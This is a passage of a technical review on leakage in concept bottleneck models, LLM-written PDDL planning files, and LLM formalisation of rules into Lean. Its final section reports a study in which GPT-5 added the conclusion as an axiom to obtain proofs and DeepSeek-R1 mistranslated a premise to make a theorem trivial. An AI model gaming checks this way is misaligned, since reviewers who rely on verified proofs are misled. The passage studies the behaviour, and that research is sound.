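Parisini and colleagues define leakage with mutual information. I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the value the network reports, and Y the correct final answer. Concepts-task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

so that the reported value is more informative about the answer than the true concept is. Interconcept leakage occurs when

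I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ),

so that two reported concepts are more informative about each other than the true ones are. Some shared information is normal, because a useful concept has to help predict the answer. Only the excess counts as leakage.

Leakage differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which the network attaches the wrong meaning to a concept. A shortcut can occur with hard concepts. Enough concept labels will expose a shortcut, but they don't expose leakage in the same way, because concept values of 0.93 and 0.97 both agree with a label of 1.

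Parisini and colleagues illustrate leakage with a task in which the correct answer is yes if either of two concepts, c₁ or c₂, is present. The scores below are invented to show the mechanism in isolation.

| c₁ | c₂ | Correct answer | Score for c₁ | "Yes" if the score is above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.1 | No |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.4 | Yes |
| Present | Absent | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |
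| Present | Present | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

The score for c₁ is always right when rounded to 0 or 1. But the head can get every answer right from this score alone, without using c₂. If the four cases are equally common, the answer has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the true c₁ removes 0.31 bits, while the score removes all 0.81, so 0.5 bits have leaked from the task into the score. The score also carries 0.5 bits about c₂, although the true concepts are independent.

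Suppose a reviewer confirms that c₁ is absent in the second row's case and replaces 0.4 with 0. The head's answer then changes from a correct "yes" to a wrong "no". Correcting c₂ as well doesn't help, because the head never uses it.

Parisini and colleagues trained real models on this task. In a model with hard concepts, the unrounded scores for c₁ were close to the true values. A jointly trained soft model with λ = 1 had about the same concept accuracy, but its scores for c₁ also varied with c₂ and with the answer. When they lowered λ to 0.01, the scores for c₁ followed the answer more closely than they followed c₁. Replacing predicted concepts with true ones steadily improved the hard model, and models with more leakage did worse under the same test.

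### From early demonstrations to leakage scores

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence. It trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images of handwritten digits with no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore always false and could not help to predict whether a digit was odd or even. A head that received only the two concept scores should have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%. The concept network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so it had not been trained to pass on information about that task. A soft score reflects how far an image lies from the network's boundary between, for example, "4" and "not 4", and this distance carries information about the image's general appearance.

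In another of their tests, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent concepts were true, and the model had labels for only two of them. Predictions from the correct values of those two concepts scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two named concepts also carried information about the third.

Hard concepts prevent most of this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial datasets in which the concepts were irrelevant to the answer. Soft models were still highly accurate, while the accuracy of hard models fell to about 50%. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that hard concepts can leak too, since even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about simple images. Parisini and colleagues treat their hard models as free of leakage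 by construction. The two positions are compatible because the head in Parisini's models learns only from true concept values, so it cannot learn to use information in the concept network's mistakes.

Accuracy can't replace a direct measurement of leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two soft models that both had perfect concept and task accuracy on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, so an auditor who checked the concepts against labels would have passed both. Given the true concepts, one model's head did as well as a head trained on them from the start, and the other's fell 67 percentage points short.

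Their two scores, CTL for concepts-task leakage and ICL for interconcept leakage, take the excess mutual information for each concept or pair, scale it to lie between 0 and 1, and average it. For c₁ in the table above, CTL is 0.5 / 0.81, or about 0.62. Across eight datasets, including one of skin lesions, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall under true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. They also identified four conditions that increase leakage:

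- The training puts too little weight on concept accuracy. More weight helps, but leakage in soft models levels off above zero, and too much weight can make the training fail.
- The concept values have more room than the concept needs. Logits leaked more than probabilities.
- The concept list is incomplete. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model.
- The head is too simple for the true relationship. This increased leakage in 7 of 9 kinds of model.

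CTL measures one concept at a time, so it can miss a signal that two scores carry only in combination. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead estimate I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that all the reported values together add about the answer once the true concepts are known. On artificial data, their estimates fell as expected when they reduced the leakage. But the estimates depended on which program computed them, and some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

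Researchers have since used the newer scores. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both CTL and ICL, and *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) includes CTL in a set of standard tests. Alshami and colleagues found that soft concepts leak more than hard ones, and that hard models are often less accurate and more difficult to train.

A low leakage score does not prove that the concepts determine the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzynski, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs and found almost no leakage in one of them (CTL 0.0017), because that design predicts the answer from the image without using its concept scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that doesn't rely on mutual information. The developer shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about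 the image or the answer, and retrains the model. If its answers are still accurate, the information must be reaching them some other way.

### Overwriting a concept as a test

In a concept intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept with another value and observes how the answer changes. This can correct the system, and it also tests whether the concept does what its name implies. If the head uses the concepts as their names imply, supplying true values should improve its answers, or at least not make them worse.

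Parisini and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy as proof that a standard concept bottleneck model leaks, but they don't think good results rule leakage out. Concept embedding models, for example, can respond well to interventions while leaking heavily. These models represent each concept by a long list of numbers instead of a single score, and an intervention switches between a "present" list and an "absent" list. Both lists can carry information about the answer, so the switch leaves much of the leaked information in place. In earlier experiments that Parisini and colleagues cite, removing up to 90% of the concepts from a dataset of bird photographs hardly changed the accuracy of these models.

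Choosing what value to enter is also a practical problem, because a logit for "definitely present" would have to be infinite. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain that developers usually substitute a high value from the range the network normally produces, and criticise this practice as having no basis in probability theory.

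Their main criticism is that standard training requires each value to contain its concept but not to exclude other information. To test this, they left some factors off the concept list and measured how much the model's internal values revealed about them beyond what the true concepts explained. In one set of images, an ordinary network's values removed 35.0% of the uncertainty about the omitted factor, compared with 28.1% for a concept bottleneck model. On the bird photographs, the figure was 3.8% for both. The difference was larger in a third dataset, with 45.5% for the ordinary network and 18.1% for the bottleneck model.

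Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty that pushes each value to depend only on its own concept. The strongest setting eliminated the leak in the first dataset but lowered accuracy on the final task from 99.9% to 24.9%. On the bird photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. They argue that these losses should not count against the method, because the listed concepts never contained enough information for the higher scores.

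### Is some leakage benign?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from losses like these. Concept labels are expensive, and developers can rarely anticipate every concept a task will need. A model recognising reptiles without the concept "scales" must get the missing information elsewhere or make many mistakes. If concept lists are usually incomplete, banning leakage makes concept models too inaccurate to use.

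The paper therefore proposes a category of benign leakage, with two conditions. Let R be the part of the model's internal values that an intervention leaves alone, C̄ᵢ the part that a person overwrites when correcting concept i, and X the input. Sufficiency requires

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

so that R contains everything relevant to the answer that the named concepts lack. Localisation requires

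I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where "−i" means all the concepts except i. The part that a person overwrites should contribute as much to the answer as the true concept does, so that a correction has its proper effect. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have been set to their true values.

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model also had 500 unnamed values, while the comparison model had only the 22 concepts.

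| | 22 concepts only | 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values |
|---|---|---|
| Concept score (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 93.90 | 93.65 |
| Correct species | 47.61% | 73.31% |

The larger model also responded better to interventions. For a typical species, the larger and smaller models shared 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest head weights, compared with 4.45 for two copies of the smaller model trained from different random starting points. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the leaky model is just as interpretable by the usual measures, and that objections are mostly unfalsifiable because critics don't define interpretability. A partial explanation from an accurate model also seems more useful than one from a model that is wrong half the time.

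This is a fair challenge to loose talk about interpretability, but interpretability has a testable definition for oversight. If the log contains the whole basis for a decision, two cases with identical logged concepts must get the same decision. A model that passes only hard concepts to a fixed head always meets this condition, even if it is inaccurate, but a model with 500 unnamed values might not. Since the two models' concepts were about equally good, most of the extra 26 points of accuracy presumably came from those unnamed values. The overlap in the five largest weights doesn't rule this out, because hundreds of smaller weights can add up to more than five large ones.

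A short list of hard concepts can completely explain a model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that no model can fully explain its predictions if the concept list is incomplete is therefore true only of the correct answer, which depends on things outside the list. Someone who wants the best diagnosis may reasonably choose the leaky model, while someone who has to justify a refusal of treatment may need the model with hard concepts.

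Another experiment in the paper suggests that interventions are a weaker test than they seemed. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no bottleneck and no reward for predicting concepts. Training used the concept labels only in an extra term that set a few chosen internal values to the true concepts and penalised wrong answers. People could then improve the network's answers by overwriting those values. After training, the values matched the concepts moderately well, scoring about 81 where 50 is chance. So a good response to interventions shows that the head can use what a person enters, but not that the named concepts determined the original answer.

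### When a correct correction does harm

Interventions are usually partial in practice, because a doctor reviewing a case will check a few concepts and leave the rest. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) examines the effects of these partial interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote it, as did Christopher Banerji, who also co-wrote the paper by Parisini and colleagues.

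They prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, while a correct intervention does unlimited harm. In an invented example of their construction, a severity score gives 1 point for fever and 3 points if a cancer has spread, and only fever is on the concept list. The model also keeps an unnamed value, which is 1 if its fever reading differs from whether the cancer has actually spread and 0 if they match. The head compares this value with the fever reading to work out whether the cancer has spread.

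A patient with a fever and cancer that has spread should score 4. The network misses the fever and reports 0 for it. The cancer has spread, so the fever reading and the spread value differ, and the unnamed value is 1. From the fever reading and the unnamed value, the head correctly infers that the cancer has spread and outputs 0 + 3 = 3. A nurse then corrects the fever reading to 1. The unnamed value is still 1, so the head now infers that the cancer has not spread and outputs 1 + 0 = 1. This accurate correction increases the error from 1 point to 3. If the spread were worth 100 points, the error would grow to 100.

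Verghese and colleagues also looked for this harm in trained models. They built 80 lists of 50 concepts for the bird photographs and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts improved the average result slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. A second training term, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse, reduced this to 51.4% and cut the average size of the worst harm by 92.6%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

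The average harm was small even before the second term, with the error measure rising by 0.0054 at the worst point. But an average over many images can hide larger harm in individual cases. An expert would also choose which concepts to check, so harm might be more or less common than with random orders. The results still narrow the case for benign leakage, because a model can meet both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions and still mislead a person who corrects only one concept. Verghese and colleagues conclude that developers should judge leakage by every partial correction an overseer might make.

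### Solvers with real-valued inputs

The heads in these experiments were linear models or neural networks, not solvers, so conclusions about solver layers are inferences. Any solver that accepts real numbers can still receive extra information through them. In the driving example, a probabilistic logic system receives a probability for each concept. Suppose that drivers in the training data also stopped for ice, which is not on the concept list. On an icy road with no red light or pedestrian, the network could output 0.4 for "red light" and 0.4 for "pedestrian". Both round correctly to "absent", but the probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car stops. The log would show that the car stopped with neither present, and would contain no record of ice.

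If the system rounded the concepts before applying the rule, the car would drive onto the ice. That is a worse decision, but developers who saw it in testing would learn that the list was incomplete. They could also look for such gaps by running the written rule on true concept values from past cases. If the rule alone is right 60% of the time and the whole system is right 90% of the time, the concepts as named can't account for the difference.

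A solver with a fixed, human-written rule probably limits leakage in one respect, because it can use a number only as its formula specifies. A neural head, by contrast, can learn that 0.4 means "c₁ is absent but c₂ is present". But Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when the head was too simple for the task, and a short written rule often will be. If developers train the network through the solver, the network could learn to encode the missing information in values that change the formula's output. Existing experiments don't show which effect is larger.

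Extra information is harder to keep out of predicted quantities than out of concepts. Rounding a concept's probability to 0 or 1 removes nearly all the room for it, but a predicted gain in years of life is supposed to be a real number. A network that added 0.1 years for every insured patient would decide close cases by insurance status, and its average accuracy would barely change. Rounding to whole years would reduce this effect, but it would also create ties and could magnify a small difference near a rounding boundary. Auditors couldn't calculate CTL for these predictions, because it requires true values, which the hospital doesn't have.

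Partial corrections could also do harm in a solver layer that has no hidden signal. Suppose training on regret has multiplied the hospital's predictions by ten, to 60, 40 and 30 for patients A, B and C. The two beds still go to A and B. A doctor who reads the label "years of life" sees that 60 is absurd for A and enters the true value, 6. The solver now compares 6, 40 and 30, and gives the beds to B and C. The total gain falls from 10 years to 7, and it returns to 10 only if somebody also corrects C's number.

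## Planning problems written by language models

A language model that writes the solver's problem supplies the facts, the goal and sometimes the rules, so all of these inputs are learned. Planning is a good test of this design because researchers can run a finished plan and see whether it does what the user asked.

### Classical planning and PDDL

In classical planning, the starting state is known and every action has a predictable result. The usual language for such problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) explain in *LLMs as Planning Modelers* that a PDDL description consists of two files. The domain file defines the kinds of facts that can be true and the actions available, which stay the same from case to case. The problem file lists the objects, starting facts and goal of one case.

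Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A state s is the set of all facts that are currently true. If s contains the preconditions of action a, the next state is

(s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) is the set of facts that a makes false and add(a) the set it makes true. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

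Suppose the hospital wants to move patient C into bed 1, which is free but dirty. The starting facts are (waiting C), (free bed1) and (dirty bed1), and the goal is (in C bed1). One action cleans a free, dirty bed. The other admits a patient:

```
(:action admit
  :parameters (?p ?b)
  :precondition (and (waiting ?p) (free ?b) (clean ?b))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?b) (not (waiting ?p)) (not (free ?b))))
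```

Here ?p stands for any patient and ?b for any bed. The shortest valid plan is to clean bed 1 and then admit C.

Now suppose the model that wrote this file left out (clean ?b). The planner returns a one-step plan, to admit C to bed 1. VAL, a standard program for checking plans, confirms that C is waiting and the bed is free, applies the effects, and finds that the goal holds. The plan is valid, and no plan is shorter, but it puts C in a dirty bed.

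Leaving a precondition out of a planning problem produces no error message. Every plan that worked with the precondition still works without it, and some new ones may work too, so the omission can never make a solvable problem unsolvable.

### Writing the problem or proposing the plan

*LLM+P* (2023) introduced a pipeline in which a language model turns a written request into a PDDL problem file, a classical planner solves it, and the system translates the plan into ordinary language. The pipeline found optimal plans for most test problems, while language models alone failed to produce even a workable plan for most of them. The pipeline needs a ready-made domain file, as Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDDLCoder*. At the hospital, staff would already have written the rules for cleaning and admitting in that file, and the model would add only the objects, starting facts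 and goal.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed a different division of work, in which the language model suggests candidate plans and external checkers test them against a formal model of the domain. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes the language model in this framework as an approximate source of knowledge. The guarantee of correctness comes from the checkers, so it is only as good as their rules. A checker whose rules lacked the cleaning condition would also approve the dirty bed.

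With LLM+P, a reviewer can compare the starting facts and goal with the original request. They can also look for the decision basis directly by changing one fact and running the planner again to see whether the plan changes. With LLM-Modulo, they can read the plan, the checkers' rules and the reasons for any rejections. But if several plans would have passed, the reviewer can't tell from the rules why the model suggested this one. A planner's choice can be arbitrary too, since many planners return the first valid plan they find, but a reviewer can usually reproduce the search.

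In either design, the model may make the important decision when it writes the goal. If a doctor asks for the neediest patient to get bed 1 and the model writes (in C bed1), the model has chosen patient C, and the planner only works out how to get C into the bed.

### Parsing, solving and meaning

A PDDL file parses if it follows the language's grammar, and it is solvable if some plan reaches its goal. A file can meet both conditions and still not be faithful to the user's request, as the dirty-bed file shows.

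*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures these properties separately. It has 145,918 pairs of written descriptions and correct problem files, in three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions state every fact, while others summarise, for example by asking for all the blocks to be in one tower. The model also receives the correct domain file.

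Many files can express the same problem, so comparing their text would not work. Zuo and colleagues' program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts. It then adds any facts that the goal implies and looks for a one-to-one match with the correct graph. With three blocks, for instance, a goal that puts block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3 implies that block 3 is on the table. A file that also states this fact describes the same problem.

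Of the files that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. A version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that Zuo and colleagues had trained for the task scored highest, with 34.2% correct. Many errors were added object types that the supplied domain did not use, and accuracy was much higher when the researchers ignored types. The low scores therefore partly reflect a failure to follow the domain's conventions rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

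These figures are now out of date, although *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) still cites the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that writing specifications is the bottleneck for verified agents. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on samples of about 60 problems. Its pipeline accepts a file only if it parses, fits the domain, has a plan that VAL confirms, and passes review by a language model acting as a critic. Each model had up to three attempts. The table shows results for prompts without a worked example.

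| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: correct | PDDL 2.1: accepted | PDDL 2.1: matched the reference file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 25.0% |

On Planetarium, nearly all the solvable files that strong models write are now also correct. However, four of GPT-5.5's 59 files passed every check but described a different problem. A worked example raised GPT-5.5's score to 98.3% and GPT-4.1-mini's to 41.7%.

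PDDL 2.1 adds durations, numbers such as fuel levels, and a quantity to minimise or maximise. The very low scores in the last column come from a much stricter test, in which the objects, facts, goal and objective must match the reference apart from the objects' names. A faithful file can fail this test. On Planetarium, all of Opus 4.7's files were correct, but only 76.7% passed it. Rosa and colleagues did find real mistakes in the PDDL 2.1 files, including missing objectives and missing starting values. If a file leaves out the instruction to minimise fuel, the planner can return a valid plan that wastes fuel.

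The descriptions in these tests were also tidy and close in structure to PDDL, and people supplied the domain. *Visual Task Modeling and Automated Planning for Humanoid Robots in Education* (2026) used less tidy conditions to test a robot designed to help teach autistic people. Whenever the model returned PDDL, the file parsed. The system handled almost all tasks with up to four items, but with five to nine it sometimes misidentified the actions that had already taken place. In other cases it recorded them correctly but left them in the remaining plan.

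### When the model also writes the rules

In Laule and colleagues' tests, the model had to write both files. It received a general description and the names and essential parameters of the actions, but not their preconditions or effects. The researchers then ran each plan in a simulator with the correct rules. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, their system, PDDLCoder, solved 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with 45.3% for the better of two earlier methods.

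An error like the one in the dirty bed example occurred in one of the four test domains. A robot arm had to move coloured rings between pegs, and the description did not say that a ring underneath another cannot be lifted out. Models often left this condition out of the rules, so the planner returned plans that pulled out the lower ring. PDDLCoder catches such errors with another language model call, which checks the plan for impossible steps using the description but not the PDDL files. Without this reviewer, success on the ring problems fell from 93.3% to 40.0%, and overall success fell by 20.8 percentage points.

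When the same model planned without writing PDDL, it solved 96.7% of the ring problems. It seems to have respected the stacking constraint when it planned, but often failed to write it down as a rule. Formalisation can therefore omit a constraint that the model can otherwise apply, and a reviewer reading the file has to notice that the rule is missing.

Even with the plan reviewer, nine of the 106 runs ended with a plan that worked under the model's own rules but failed in the simulator. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31b, the number was 31. A few of these failures may come from the step that translates plans into the simulator's terms, which was 98.1% reliable when tested on correct plans.

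### Errors that planner feedback can find

Many systems send the planner's error messages back to the model and ask for a correction. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, describe a delivery problem with a missing road. The file parses, but the truck can't move, so the planner finds no plan. The feedback identifies the missing road and the model adds it. Their loop ends as soon as the planner succeeds, so it would never try to repair the dirty-bed file.

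| Error in the file | What the planner returns |
|---|---|
| Undeclared object or misspelt fact | An error message |
| Missing starting fact that every plan needs | No plan |
| Missing starting fact that only some plans need | A valid plan, perhaps longer than necessary |
| Missing precondition | A valid plan that may be impossible or unsafe |
| Missing goal condition | A valid plan that may stop too soon |
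| Missing objective | A valid plan that may cost too much |

Planner feedback is thus good at finding files that allow too little, but it often misses files that allow too much, which is usually the more serious error for safety.

The measured gains fit this pattern. Rosa and colleagues found that repair raised the acceptance rate of GPT-4.1-mini's Planetarium files by 16.7 percentage points, but the share of correct files by only 8.3. In three other domains, acceptance rose from 40.0% to 41.7% while exact matches with the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7%, so some repairs replaced a matching file with one that didn't match. More feedback isn't always better. In *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (2025), solver messages alone worked better than solver and validator messages together in a delivery domain, but not in block stacking.

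Fine-tuning can help more than repairing files with feedback. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on correct examples, the solvable share of its parseable files rose from 9.7% to 80.1%, and feedback then added only 0.6 percentage points. Feedback raised GPT-OSS-20B's share from 29.7% to 37.6%, but this only made up for the drop that fine-tuning had caused.

A system needs information from outside the file to find a missing precondition. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a household robot with two checks. If the planner finds no plan, a language model looks for gaps in the rules, such as a missing action for starting the microwave. If it finds one, a language model reviews the plan for common sense and might add a step to close the fridge after taking out a beer.

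Such reviews can be unreliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The sample is small. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, and a stronger model may do better.

People can also write test cases. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), a repair is successful if the plans that must work do, and the plans that must fail do so at a stated step. The hospital could require that admitting a patient to a dirty bed fails at the first step, and the faulty file would then fail the test. Staff could write such cases without knowing PDDL and reuse them whenever the rules change, but they would have to anticipate the mistake.

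Another kind of feedback uses landmarks, which are facts that every valid plan must make true at some point. The fact (clean bed1) is a landmark in the correct hospital problem but not in the faulty version, so comparing the landmarks would reveal the error. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) tests landmark feedback, alone and combined with plan validation, but its experiments start from a correct domain, which a hospital that needed a model to write one would not have.

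### How well language models plan without a planner

The assumption behind LLM-Modulo and LLM+P, that language models cannot plan reliably, no longer holds for strong models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models the PDDL files for 360 new tasks in eight domains, with no tools, and checked every plan with VAL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best classical planner, with 30 minutes per task, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the plans were hundreds of steps long.

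Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the files with a random string. This makes no difference to a planner, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell to 231 and GPT-5's to 152. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a smaller block-stacking test in which renaming cut a model's valid plans from 67.5% to 40.0%. A language model's plan can therefore depend on the objects' names, even when the rules and facts are the same. That conflicts with the premise that a decision follows from the rule and the inputs alone.

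Direct planning from ordinary language is also less dependable. Reasoning step by step, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5% of Laule and colleagues' problems and none of those with more than 100 objects. With PDDLCoder, it solved 89.6%. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, their small fine-tuned model with a planner succeeded on 78.0% of delivery problems, while DeepSeek-R1, the best model planning directly, succeeded on 56.8%. This comparison may overstate the pipeline's advantage, because their definition of planner success requires only that the planner can solve the file the model wrote.

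Models can also fail to notice that a task is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that four older models, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 without built-in reasoning, recognised only 8.9% of unsolvable cases. This is weak evidence about current models. A planner that searches every possibility can prove that no plan exists, which matters if a hospital tells a family that it had no way to admit C.

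Planners still have other advantages. Some guarantee the shortest plan, and planners can solve some of these tasks in seconds on one processor core. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. But showing that a plan is valid doesn't require a planner, because VAL can check a language model's plan against a PDDL file just as well as it checks a planner's.

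A faithful file therefore matters more to a reviewer than which program did the search. Even the language models that matched the planners started from correct PDDL files. The planner is most useful when someone contests the result. If C's family asks whether C would have been admitted sooner if bed 2 had been clean, staff can change that one fact and run the same search again. A language model given the same change might return a different plan for reasons unrelated to bed 2.

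## Rules and contracts translated into logic

When a language model translates a statute or contract into logic, a reviewer has to compare the formulas with the original wording, because researchers can't test them by running them in a simulator, as they can with a planning file.

### Faithful translations and valid proofs

A proof is valid if its conclusion follows from its axioms, the statements it takes as given. It can be valid even if those axioms misstate the rule or contract they were translated from. A proof checker has no access to the original text, so it can confirm only that the proof is valid.

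Suppose someone wants to prove that patient C must get a bed. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, this takes two lines, apart from declaring the names:

```
axiom h : GetsBed C
theorem goal : GetsBed C := h
```

The axiom states that C gets a bed, and the theorem proves the same claim from it, so the proof is valid but worthless. A faithful version would derive the claim from the hospital's ventilator rule and the fact that C is on a ventilator. Lean accepts both versions, and its output doesn't show which one is faithful.

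A sentence in a legal text can have several reasonable readings. *FOL-Proof* (2026) counts a formalisation as faithful if it is logically equivalent to at least one admissible reading, meaning that the two agree in every possible situation. Take the rule "Patients over 65 and patients on ventilators with a doctor's referral have priority." The referral could be required for both groups or only for patients on ventilators. A formalisation of either reading is faithful by this definition, but the two give different answers for a 70-year-old who has no referral and isn't on a ventilator. A reviewer therefore also needs to know which reading the system used and who chose it.

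### Do models change the axioms to get a proof?

A language model that writes both the axioms and the proof could make a hard proof easy by changing the axioms. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether this happens. It defines formalisation gaming as unfaithful translation, intentional or not, that lets a proof succeed where a faithful translation would have failed.

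Researchers gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The models had to decide whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain, and prove any "true" or "false" answer in Lean. In the single-pass version, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. In some runs, it chose the answer itself. In others, the researchers told it which answer to prove, sometimes with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. When they specified the answer, they ran each problem twice, once with "true" as the target and once with "false", so a model that distorted the axioms to fit the target would have proved both.

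Lean accepted the code in 87% to 99% of the single-pass outputs. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming. When free to choose, the models answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases.

Kim and colleagues used another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to judge whether formalisations were faithful. It rated the formalisations behind 95 of the 124 wrong answers as faithful. A valid proof from faithful axioms can't reach a wrong conclusion, so some of these cases must come from faulty problems, ambiguous questions or the judge's mistakes. The researchers found eight problems with contradictory premises or a wrong label. The hint may also have had some effect, since 34.7% of the wrong answers with it rested on unfaithful formalisations, compared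 with 16.0% without it, though these are only 17 and 12 cases.

The results were different when the researchers split translation and proof between two calls. The first call wrote the axioms and the theorem, and the second received them with instructions to supply only the proof. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself, as in the two-line example. Most of the others were everyday knowledge missing from the premises, invented facts, or contradictions, from which anything follows. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, those runs took more attempts than the rest (2.06 against 1.31 on average), so it probably tended to add axioms after earlier proofs had failed.

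DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it mistranslated some premises from the start. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be tested is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule that medals won in the host city count as medals won at the games held there. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as referring to the last Olympics, so the premise and the conclusion became identical. Its written reasoning included the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The proof was valid, the answer matched the correct label, and the judge missed the error. GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully and then added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain".

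An auditor can easily catch axioms added during the proof, because a program can compare the axioms before and after it. That comparison can't catch a premise that was wrong from the start, so someone has to check the premises against the English. Separating the two steps also made the answers less accurate. On the larger of the two problem sets, accuracy fell from about 86% to 70% for GPT-5 and to 76% for DeepSeek-R1.

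The study covers two models from 2025 and contains few confirmed cases of unfaithful translation. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six errors it had missed, as well as some false alarms. They warn that correct answers may also rest on undetected unfaithful formalisations. They did not test stronger pressure to cheat. The two-step design also did not let the model repair a bad translation, which may have encouraged it to add axioms.

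### Contracts and the assumptions they leave out

Logic puzzles usually state everything a proof needs, but contracts don't. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this with ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a contract passage, P, with a claim about it, H. The original labels record how people interpret the contract. Wang and colleagues relabelled a sample by strict logic:

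- H is entailed if P and not-H can't both be true.
- H is contradicted if P and H can't both be true.
- H is neutral in all other cases.

Of the 109 labels that changed, 89 changed to neutral. One passage says that the recipient may use confidential information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The claim is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Many readers would accept that the claim follows, but a solver searches for a case where the passage is true and the claim is false. One such case is when the parties disclosed the purpose in an email and never wrote it into the agreement. If someone adds the assumption that the agreement states every disclosed purpose, the claim is entailed.

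The solver can't decide whether to add that assumption. A court might accept it because the parties clearly shared it, or reject it because it's the point in dispute. Some assumptions are so ordinary that nobody writes them down, such as that a contractual duty doesn't require anyone to break the law, but a solver must be given even those. Whoever supplies them makes a legal judgement, and if a language model supplies them, that judgement is a learned input. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the contract required only that a party return materials on request. The model's formalisation added permissions and a clause that kept duties in force after the contract ended.

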